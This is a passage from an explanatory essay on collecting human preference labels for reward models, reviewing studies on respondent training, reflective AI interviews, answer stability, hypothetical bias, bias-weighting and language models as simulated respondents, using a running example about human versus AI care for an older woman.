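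The regret model assumes that respondents can recognise good behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that people are less likely to manage this where they have little expertise. Hardly anyone knows how good a life with AI care could be, so few people could say how far Week B falls short of that.

### Training respondents and rewording the question

Developers can try to get people to answer in the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of doing this. Participants learned a game in which a van earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep and loses a point or two for most moves. They then compared pairs of short drives. Because the researchers had set the points, they could calculate which drive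 each formula favoured.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed either the total reward or the regret beside each drive, without telling anyone to use it. In the second, they taught participants to calculate one of the two and choose by it, and gave them feedback on practice questions. In the third, they changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups read either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for total reward) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

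The table shows the share of answers that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | Match with total reward | Match with regret | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% | 39 to 43 |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% | 10 |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% | 10 |
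| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% | 9 |

Showing participants the figures had a large effect, but developers can do this only if they already know the reward function they are trying to learn. Training also worked when participants stayed with the same game. When they moved to a new game about a spaceship, they kept using total reward but followed regret no more than the control group did. Participants who had learned about regret found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers think the calculation tired them. The control groups' choices also already matched regret better than total reward, which left less room for training on regret to improve the match.

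The new wording raised the match with total reward by about 10 points (p = 0.016) and made no clear difference for regret (p = 0.71). In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the van ended up. Contrary to their intention, the question moved answers significantly towards regret. Developers therefore can't assume a question will have the effect its wording suggests, and should first test different versions on random groups.

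These results are less certain than the p-values imply. The tests for the rewording experiment treat each group's roughly 440 answers as independent, although they came from only nine people. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 people recruited for that experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

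Participants could also follow a rule without believing in it. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to choose by total reward rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated theirs at 6.3. Answers that matched a model more closely also did not always produce a better reward function. Reward functions learned from the answers of people trained on total reward led to worse driving than those learned from the control group's answers, partly because of the problem with constants described above.

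This matters more for welfare than for driving. The researchers chose the points in the game, so they could check whether a reward function was right. There is no such check for the woman's life, because nobody has set points for it. If developers train people to ignore how strange Week B feels and more of them then choose it, this shows that people can follow the instruction, but not that they have changed their minds about what is good for her. Training is easier to defend when it only clarifies the question, for example by teaching people to judge an ordinary week separately from its later effects.

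### Talking it through with an AI system

Another approach is to help people work out what they think before training a reward model on it. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) builds a separate reward model for each person from a conversation with a language model. The researchers argue that people often don't already have preferences about new situations and have to construct them.

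In their first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent behaved respectfully on a small farm, where each of four agents owned an orchard. The conversation went like this:

1. The system picked a few varied clips, and the participant explained why the agent's behaviour in each was or wasn't respectful.
2. A language model guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others that she might consider.
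3. She explained why these features did or didn't matter to her. If her idea of respect had changed, she could go through the clips again.
4. The system then looked for a clip that it found hard to classify and asked her about it.

For step 4, the system measures its uncertainty as 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it gives to "respectful" and "disrespectful". A clip with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.2, and one with 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and then labels each new clip yes or no instead of comparing two clips.

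Each participant then labelled 50 clips, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 clips per person held out from training. They compared the full system with a version that used participants' explanations of the clips but left out the reflective dialogue, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 labelled clips per person. A second study repeated the comparison with nine people and dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should endanger.

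| Reward model | Respect on the farm | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations only | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One neural network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

(The farm figures are averages of the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful clips, so guessing would give 50%. The network figures for the car are for those that received a list of each dilemma's features.)

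Reflection added 9 points in the first study (95% interval 5 to 13) and 12 in the second (4 to 27). The dialogue took 16 to 18 minutes on average and used four to six clips per person. Needing so few clips is an advantage when labels are scarce, but with 30 labels per person the ordinary networks did much better on the car dilemmas. Participants also agreed more about the car than about respect, which helps explain why a single network for everyone worked for the car but not for respect. The samples were small, and the researchers used GPT-3.5, a language model that was old by 2025, so the accuracy figures are probably a poor guide to what newer systems could do.

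The conversations also included information that a choice between two options leaves out. Participants used 12 features between them to judge respect, and only two of them used the same set. Most participants also applied conditions, so that one feature mattered only when another was present, or one took priority over another.

Conditions like these could easily change what an answer about the two weeks means. Suppose two respondents both think an AI companion is good for the woman if she asks for one, but that nobody should give her one by default. One chooses Week B because he assumes she asked. The other chooses Week A because nothing in the description indicates that she did. The reward model receives opposite labels from people who hold the same view. Researchers could avoid this by asking a few dozen people what would change their answer and adding the most common conditions to the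 descriptions.

### Does reflection uncover values or create them?

In interviews afterwards, participants in the respect study said that their ideas had developed during the conversation. Many had started with simple rules about staying in one's own orchard. Several reconsidered their definitions after the system suggested alternatives, though at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, but it could also mean that the system was steering people.

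The accuracy figures can't show whether the conversation revealed values participants already held or gave them new ones, because participants labelled the test clips afterwards. Suppose the system suggests that a respectful agent collects rubbish before picking apples, and a participant adopts the idea and uses it to label the test clips. A reward model given the conversation will predict her labels better than one without it, whether she had always cared about rubbish or had never thought of it until the system brought it up.

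To find out, researchers could ask people to choose between the two weeks both before and after a conversation, and vary what the interviewer suggests. Suppose a random half first hears about the value of human company and the other half about the value of reliable care. Afterwards, 60% of the first group and 45% of the second choose Week A. The difference in log-odds is 0.61, nearly three-quarters of the 0.85 gap from the original 70–30 split. A reward model would learn that difference as part of people's values, even though chance determined which topic each person heard about first.

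Some of this influence may be legitimate. A respondent who hadn't thought about the neighbour may be glad that someone mentioned him. The researchers could test this by giving each group the other group's suggestions and asking again. If the two groups then give similar answers, the suggestions probably worked as reminders. If the answers still depend on which suggestions came first, the interviewer's choice of order is shaping them. Similar answers wouldn't prove that people had discovered their real values, since one interviewer could push both groups in the same direction. Using several interviewers, including humans, would help check for that.

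How much steering matters depends on what the answers are for. If annotators are extending the developers' judgement, an interviewer that brings them closer to the developers' view works as intended. If they are giving evidence about how lonely the woman would be, accurate information improves their answers, but an interviewer that persuades without informing worsens the evidence. People may also have had no settled view before the conversation, in which case their later answers can't show what they thought earlier.

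Members of a panel with authority can change their minds during an interview and their answers still count, just as legislators often change their minds during a debate and still vote. But the panel's authority depends on its independence from the developers, which an interviewer they built and trained could undermine. Coyne makes a related criticism of Anthropic, which wanted annotators to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but also discussed hard cases with them in an online chat. He thinks these discussions diluted the annotators' judgement, though he allows that they may have been necessary in practice. An AI interviewer would have that kind of discussion with every respondent, so a panel that used one would need the right to see its instructions and change them.

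Whatever the answers are for, a respondent may realise during a conversation that she chose Week A because machines make her uneasy, and decide that this is no reason to think the woman in the scenario would be worse off. That would improve her answer. But she may just as easily find a respectable argument for her unease, perhaps with the interviewer's help in phrasing it.

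## Are the answers stable, and do they match what people do?

Respondents who change their answers after a conversation may have learned something, but people also change their answers without new information. A single preference label can't show whether the same person would have chosen differently a few days later.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how often people change their answers when they see the same comparison again. They showed participants pairs of imagined patients who needed a kidney and asked who should receive the only one available. Each session had 60 pairs, and participants could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

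This pair from the second study divided people almost evenly:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose Patient A 52.9% of the time. On average, each participant gave their usual answer to this pair 86.4% of the time. On three easy pairs, where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was at least 99%. Across the contested pairs in both studies, people departed from their usual answer 10–15% of the time, and 47 of the 52 people in the second study changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

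These rates understate how often two answers from the same person to the same question conflict. If someone gives her usual answer 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), because either one could be the exception.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the unusual answers. People took longer over them, averaging 13.7 seconds for the pair above compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. In the second study, people could also take back each choice before it became final, and they did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs.

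A better explanation is that some decisions were close. When the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers, they found that answers were less stable on contested pairs where the two patients had similar scores (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the model, in which equal scores mean a 50% chance of either answer. But researchers can't just leave out close decisions, because they are the most useful for learning how someone weighs one thing against another.

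When people randomly switch their answers, the scenarios' scores move closer together. Suppose 70 of 100 people usually favour Week A and 30 usually favour Week B, but each gives their usual answer only 86% of the time. Week A then gets about 64% of the labels, and its lead in log-odds falls from 0.85 to 0.59. Asking each person several times would help recover the original split.

### One person, several reward models

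Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models would choose the same patient. For comparison, they had a computer answer the same questions by a fixed rule and fitted models to its answers too.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% agreement | 88.6% |
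| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The computer never changed its rule, but its models disagreed about 12% of the time because 60 answers are too few to recover a rule exactly. Models of the same person disagreed about 20% of the time, so changes in how people answered probably account for much of the difference.

Surprisingly, people agreed with themselves only about six points more than with strangers. This comparison probably understates the gap, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which makes them less noisy than models based on one session.

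The two studies analysed only 19 and 52 people. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a similar study of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. They changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. The sample may be unusually diligent, since it includes only a third of those who passed the attention checks.

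The larger study also found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions grew. Random slips alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because they should be as common after a day as after a week. Some people based their decisions on fewer features as the study went on, which could mean they had worked out what mattered or were bored. For others, the changes looked random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection or exposure and ignore those that come from tiredness, but choices alone don't show why a person changed.

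People's general wishes may be more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 people about 22 months after they had described how they wanted an AI system to behave, and 92% agreed that their old answer still represented their preferences. However, they saw the old answer first, and it is easier to endorse your own words than to come up with them again.

### Answers without a settled view

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the question. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people answered the same political questions almost at random when asked again months later. People may give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

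A constructed preference is one that someone forms while answering, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the facts are identical. Such an answer reflects some of what the person cares about, but a different wording might have brought other concerns to mind.

Either could happen when respondents compare the two weeks. One respondent might pick Week A just to get to the next question. Another might pick it because the description mentions a neighbour, but would have picked Week B if the question had opened with missed doses of medicine.

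Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether a preference is genuine:

- **Time.** Does the person give the same answer to the same question later?
- **Wording.** Does she answer the same way when only the wording changes?
- **Order.** Does her answer depend on which option or question comes first?
- **Related questions.** Do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

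The researchers applied the first check to PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. They found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

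But they made these classifications by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a view about the content, and looked only at inconsistent ratings, so we can't tell from the figures how common non-attitudes are. People in PRISM also rated up to four replies to the same opening message, so a plain greeting might reasonably get a lower score when the other replies are better.

For the second check, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. They also ran their own survey on wording, but it adds little evidence because it had only 15 people and two pairs of harm prompts, and only one pair showed a clear effect.

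### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers would train on. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and type:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the type / variance expected from a random set of her ratings

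A ratio near 1 means an annotator's ratings of prompts on one topic, such as privacy, vary as much as a random selection of all her ratings. To simulate a small annotation project, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that removing the less consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

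The result shows that a small group's verdict can depend heavily on who is in the group. It is much weaker evidence that the removed annotators lacked genuine preferences, because the ratio doesn't compare repeated answers to the same question. An annotator gets a high ratio for judging one privacy request trivial and another dangerous, and a low ratio for rating every privacy request at 95, which might explain part of the 13-point difference.

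In the paper's appendix, the researchers also count 17 reversed prompts when only the more consistent annotators vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do, but they don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. They say it is still an open question whether removing or downweighting inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

Repeating questions is a more direct check and needn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. For a task with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 budget.

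But someone can give stable answers without judging welfare. A person who is always uneasy about machines will choose Week A every time, whatever the wording, and could pass all four checks. Researchers can therefore use repeated questions to identify noise, but not to tell a consistent bias against the unfamiliar from a consistent belief that the woman would be worse off.

### When talk is cheap

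People may also give a stable answer and then act differently. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say in a hypothetical choice, where they don't have to back up their answers, and what they do when the choice is real. Many of the definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) compare the amount people say they would pay with what they pay when their money is at stake.

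Suppose 60 of 100 families say they would pay a certain price for AI care, but only 35 sign up when the council offers it at that price. The families overstated their demand by about 1.02 in log-odds. If they overstate their demand for human carers by the same amount, the error cancels out when we compare the two, much as it seems to in the product studies that Benjamin and colleagues cite.

But families may exaggerate only their interest in the new service, perhaps to seem open-minded, and the labels would then make Week B look better than it is. An unfamiliarity penalty has the opposite effect, so the two errors could partly cancel out and be harder to detect.

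### Telling an AI system what you want, or showing it

People might also act differently than they said they would because they described their preferences badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this with lotteries, where people's choices could affect their pay.

The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions for an AI system that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their earlier choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and another copy the participant's instructions, then had both predict the new choices.

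| What the AI system received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Showing earlier choices worked slightly better than giving written instructions, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Two earlier choices were enough to work as well as the written instructions, provided they weren't from the easy questions.

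People's instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions based on a person's 13 choices, another copy of Claude that saw only these instructions correctly predicted 73% of the new choices. Text can therefore convey nearly as much as the choices. People's own instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. Writing quality also mattered, since instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own when GPT-5.4 made the predictions.

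Choices helped most for people who broke the rules of expected utility theory, the standard economic model of choice under risk. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble on a larger one, but prefer the gamble when the chances of winning each prize are cut by the same proportion. People who never broke the rules communicated about equally well through choices and instructions. Those who broke them more often were harder to predict, especially from their instructions.

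The choices gave better predictions than the instructions for 46% of people and worse predictions for 28%, with the two tied for the rest. Participants also had to pick which kind of information an AI system would use on their behalf. Excluding ties, 56% picked the kind that worked better for them, a result that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

For the two weeks, this suggests that developers should collect example choices as well as written statements of what matters in a good life. But a prediction in the experiment counts as correct if it matches what the person later chose, so a sensible rule that someone writes and then breaks by mistake is scored as a wrong prediction. The lotteries also stated every prize and probability, whereas a respondent has to imagine most of Week B.

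### When stated priorities seem to fail

A mismatch between what people say and what they choose can also come from how researchers measure the things people say they care about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found an example in PRISM. The 1,396 participants in their analysis had rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI system's answers, including factuality, safety and creativity. They then rated answers from 21 chatbots. For each quality, the researchers estimated

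weight in ratings = β + γ × stated importance

If γ is positive, people who say a quality matters more to them also reward it more.

The researchers measured each quality from the text, counting numbers and capitalised words for factuality and cautious phrases for safety. The average γ was 0.09 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.25), so stated priorities seemed to predict very little about what people rewarded.

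The researchers then measured each quality by how highly other participants had rated each chatbot on it. With this measure, the average γ was 0.93. People who gave factuality a high priority tended to favour chatbots that others found factual. When the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06, so a general liking for good chatbots can't easily explain the 0.93 average.

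The first result therefore seems to come largely from poor measures of the qualities. For example, the number of cautious phrases in an answer was almost unrelated to how safe people thought it was. The second measure has weaknesses too. It averages over many people and describes a whole chatbot rather than a particular answer. Chatbots that did well on one quality also usually did well on the others.

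The importance questions also left out length, which people rewarded. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.6 points higher, and some participants mentioned length in their written feedback. Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, even when Chen and colleagues used only earlier conversations. Their method missed most requests about length, so it is better at showing that such requests are informative than at counting them.

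Participants who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also rated it as factual. But participants' stated reasons revealed little about the answer's length or other measured features of the text, so they may describe people's impressions of an answer without identifying what produced those impressions.

The same could happen with care. Suppose respondents say that company matters most, and researchers measure company by counting visits. Week A has more visits, but some respondents may choose Week B because they think a companion who is always available would leave the woman less lonely. They would then seem to ignore their own priority. Researchers could find out whether they had by asking each respondent how much company the woman would have in each week.

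Personal information about the participants barely improved predictions of which answers they would prefer. A model fitted to everyone ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. Adding the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model for everyone, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11. People differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they favored longer answers, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. A reward model for one older woman, fitted to a handful of her answers, would probably have the same problem.

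### Three failures with different remedies

When an answer changes or doesn't match later behaviour, at least three things could have gone wrong:

| What went wrong | What researchers might see | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The person has no settled view | Answers change between sessions or wordings, with no new information | An "I can't tell" button, fuller descriptions and repeated questions |
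| She has a view but expresses it poorly | Choices are fairly consistent but don't follow from her stated priorities | Example choices, concrete requests and questions about what she perceives |
| Her view changes with experience | Answers move mainly in one direction after a trial and stay there | New labels after the trial, with a record of what she had experienced |

The wrong remedy for unstable answers can make things worse. A reflective conversation may help someone express a view she already has, but it may also create a view if she has none. Giving less weight to everyone who changes their answers would reduce noise, but it would also reduce the influence of people who changed their minds because they had learned something from using AI care.

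Researchers can separate noise from learning by asking people twice before a trial and once after it. Suppose 30 of 100 people choose Week B at first. A week later, 10 people have switched to Week B and 9 have switched away from it, so 31 now choose it. They then try an AI companion for a month, after which 24 switch to Week B and 6 switch away, raising the total to 49. In the first week, 19 people changed their answers but the total rose by only one, which looks like noise. After the trial, most of the changes were toward Week B.

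A second, randomly chosen group should answer the same questions without a trial, to check whether views change for other reasons. In the experiment with 28 days of AI conversations, the group assigned to non-personal topics served a similar purpose. Even with this comparison, a lasting change may reflect attachment instead of learning.

### Why real choices don't settle it

Researchers can't replace surveys with observed choices when the arrangement doesn't exist yet. The nearest evidence comes from people who choose today's AI companions, but they differ from people who don't. Today's products may also be very different from Week B, in which machines help the woman wash and eat.

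A council could offer one in fifty families a free month of whichever arrangement they choose. That would reduce hypothetical bias, since families would know they might get what they chose. But they would still be choosing without having tried AI care, so unease about an unfamiliar option could affect a real choice as much as an imagined one. That may be one reason people in the fourth study by Wenger and colleagues mostly chose a human even though they would receive real replies.

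Real choices also depend on what else is available. If human carers have a six-month waiting list, a family that takes AI care has shown only that it prefers AI care to waiting. The daughter may decide, and she may care about the price or her own free time. A family's decision can't show how a whole town should share its human carers, because no family faces that choice.

Even when choices are real and people know the options well, stated and revealed preferences can conflict in ways that leave it unclear which is the better guide. Ellis and Huang give two examples of causes, present bias (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) and the wish to give socially acceptable answers. A woman might say she wants to see her neighbour every week but keep choosing to stay in with her AI companion because it takes less effort. She may still be right that she would be better off going out.

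Waiting can also prevent the evidence from appearing. If a reward model gives AI care a low score because early respondents found it strange, an AI system trained on that score may advise councils against trying it. Nobody would then live in Week B, so there would be no experienced residents whose choices could show that the score was wrong.

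## Can biased labels be corrected, or can language models answer instead?

Nobody has lived through Week B yet, so developers can't ask anyone what it is like. They might try to correct the labels they already have, or ask a language model, instead of people, to choose between the weeks.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

The Bradley-Terry model treats every label as equally reliable. A common extension adds a number β, which researchers call the rationality parameter:

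P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B)))

With β at 1, this is the ordinary model. With β at 0, every choice is a coin toss, so the reward model learns nothing from the label. Developers usually fix β at one value for everybody, but Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set it separately for each label. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the question, both answers and the choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

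β = σ(k(θ − D))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a label loses half its weight, and k controls how sharply the weight falls. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so the weight β drops from 0.95 when D is 0.3 to 0.05 when D is 0.5.

The researchers tested this on questions that tend to trigger known biases. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, though it can't be more probable than the first. For each question, the researchers paired the least biased answer with a biased one. They had no human annotators, so they generated three labels favouring the biased answer for every one against it. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a small language model.

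Before this training, the small model gave the less biased answer to 42.4% of the test questions in the larger collection. Training with β fixed at 1 cut that share to 1.8%, and other fixed values did no better. Adjusting β for each label raised the share to 67.6%.

The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. Adjusting β improved the results by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four where it was right less than 55% of the time. To reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong, the researchers also needed 20 examples of each bias with known answers, which nobody has for Week A and Week B.

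The judge also has to identify which choice is the biased one. In a smaller experiment, the researchers based β only on whether a question was likely to prompt a biased answer, ignoring the answer chosen, and the method did no better than ordinary training. In the care example, the judge has to treat Week A as the suspect choice, not just notice that AI care is unfamiliar. If it gives D = 0.5 to each of the 70 choices of Week A and D = 0.3 to each of the 30 choices of Week B, then with the settings above, Week A's lead of 0.85 becomes a lead of 2.85 for Week B, regardless of why the 70 respondents chose Week A.

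Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model overrule what people say, but reply that they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That is a good defence for the Linda problem, which has a logically correct answer, but no experiment has shown that it is irrational to want human carers.

### Why less weight doesn't remove a shared bias

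Even a judge that identifies every biased label could leave the wrong week ahead. Suppose again that of the 70 respondents who chose Week A, 40 did so for the woman's sake, while the other 30 thought she would be better off in Week B but chose A out of unease. The judge identifies those 30 and sets their β to zero. That leaves 40 labels for Week A and 30 for Week B, so A still leads by 0.29. Yet 60 of the 100 respondents think Week B is better for her, because the method discards the 30 uneasy answers without recovering what those people believed about her welfare.

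The unease may also affect everyone, including the 30 who chose Week B in spite of it. A judge that treats all 100 labels alike might give each a β of 0.5. The best-fitting gap d then satisfies σ(0.5d) = 0.7, so d is 1.69. Week A's lead has doubled, because the scores must be further apart to produce the same 70%. The unease adds to the difference between the scores, and β only multiplies that difference, so no positive β shared by all the labels can put Week B ahead.

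### Fitting the bias as a separate term

Developers can instead give the bias its own term in the model and leave that term out of the score used for training. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, fitted such a term to answers from five language models. They used Samuelson and Zeckhauser's question about how to divide a road safety budget, and each of the four possible budgets took a turn as the current one. This let them fit

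score = b × (share spent on car safety) + s × (1 if this is the current budget, 0 if not)

The first part measures how much the language models valued the budget itself, and the second measures how much they favoured whichever budget was current. Using the first part alone would rank the budgets without the status quo effect.

Developers could do the same with the swapped versions of the care question. In the earlier example, the status quo term was 0.90, and the remaining scores put Week A ahead by 0.49. Developers would train the AI system on the remaining scores.

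Dropping the term is the same as setting its code to zero, so the result depends on how the researchers coded it. In this example, the code is 1 when Week B is current and −1 when Week A is, so zero is halfway between. If the codes were 1 and 0, zero would mean that Week A is current. Dropping the term would then leave Week A ahead by 1.39, and the score would still include the advantage of being current.

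The same mistake is possible with familiarity. If the code is 1 for respondents who have tried an AI companion and 0 for everyone else, dropping the term gives the scores of people who have never tried one. To remove the effect of inexperience, developers have to set the code to 1.

If a reward model reads text that says which week the woman has now, it can learn the status quo effect from that sentence and build it into the score. Developers should therefore remove the sentence from the text and give the information only to the separate term.

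These corrections can work only if the biasing factor varies in the data. If every respondent is new to AI care, researchers can't separate a familiarity term from the weight on the AI system. So they need to use the designs that vary framing and experience before fitting a correction.

### A language model chooses between lives

Collecting that much human data is expensive, so it is tempting to use language models as respondents. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could predict how people choose between whole lives.

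A research assistant wrote 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs. The researchers randomly varied each person's income, age at death and year of birth, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. A similar story, published as an example but not used in the experiment, is about a folk musician who toured with her brothers, never married and died of meningitis. About 3,000 Americans each read six pairs of stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. About four weeks later, some 2,200 of them judged six more pairs, including one they had seen before. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US adult population. They also gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, and told it to answer as an adult American.

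Two people who saw the same pair of scenarios agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first, so its choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The person's own earlier answer was a better predictor still, matching 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4 has an advantage over another person partly because its answers are more consistent. The researchers assume that people answer at random with probability ν and otherwise follow their real preference. Two answers from the same person to the same pair then have a correlation of (1 − ν)². The observed correlation was 0.49, so ν is about 0.30 for people, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning.

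People also really do want different lives. The researchers estimate that, apart from random answers, an average of 20% of people prefer the less popular life in a pair. The expected correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's is then

λ × (1 − 0.30) × (1 − 0.09) × (1 − 2 × 0.20)

where λ is the probability that the model correctly infers which life most people prefer. When it fails to infer this, the researchers assume that it guesses. If λ were 1, the correlation would be 0.38. The actual figure was 0.33, which gives a λ of 0.86, and with reasoning λ was 0.92. Both estimates have standard errors of about 0.12, so neither rules out a perfect score.

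### What the model thought lives were worth

The researchers also compared how much people and models valued different parts of a life in terms of income, by dividing the weight on each attribute by the weight on income. They tested several older or smaller OpenAI models too.

| Model | Agreement with a person | Slope for the 28 stories | Value of a longer life, compared with people | Value of avoiding hardship at work, compared with people |
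|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, immediate answer | 66% | 1.00 | 44% higher | 32% lower |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 68% | 1.28 | 126% higher | 75% higher |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 1.30 | 5% lower | 20% higher |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.90 | 72% lower | 34% higher |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63% | 0.64 | 51% lower | 45% lower |

The slope compares how much the model and people value the stories, leaving out the effect of the randomly varied details, so it reflects things like family, career and hobbies. A slope of 1 means the differences in value between stories were about as large for the model as for people. GPT-5.4's immediate answers matched people's very well on this measure.

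The evidence on single attributes is weaker. For GPT-5.4's immediate answers, the 95% interval for the value of longevity runs from about 2% below the human value to 91% above it, so the two could be equal or very different. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 predicted choices better but valued longevity less accurately, at more than twice the human figure, a statistically significant difference. The human answers about good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

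The order of the stories affected both people's and GPT-5.4's answers, but the model's immediate answers leaned the opposite way from people's and about five times as strongly. The researchers had randomised the order and fitted a separate term for it, so the effect didn't distort the valuations. A reward model trained on the same answers without those precautions could have learned the order effect.

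The researchers then told GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, along with their answers to eight questions about attitudes to things like risk and longevity. The correlation between the model's answers and the person's choices rose from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered immediately, but fell from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The model can approximate what a typical American would choose, but these results give little reason to trust its answer for a particular person.

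### Conjoint experiments with synthetic respondents

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, September 2026) reports a less favourable test. The researchers used language models to repeat six published conjoint studies, comprising 13 experimental set-ups, on political subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Each synthetic respondent had the demographic details of a real one and saw the same profiles. The researchers chose affordable models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results may not apply to the newest ones.

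In every set-up, the profiles that models chose had much the same mix of features as the profiles that people chose, but this test was easy to pass. If 60% of the profiles that people chose had some feature, and a model choosing at random ended up with 50%, the study's distance measure would be 0.07, well below the limit of 0.3 for passing.

No model passed the test of matching individual people's choices, but the test was very hard. It required a score of 0.7 on a measure similar to accuracy, and people in the life-story study agreed with one another only 61% of the time.

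The average marginal component effects are more informative. The models often got the direction of an effect right but frequently missed its size by more than 5 percentage points, which is about the size of a typical effect in such studies. Results often differed between models by more than sampling error would explain. The published findings may also have been in the models' training data, which should have made their estimates more accurate.

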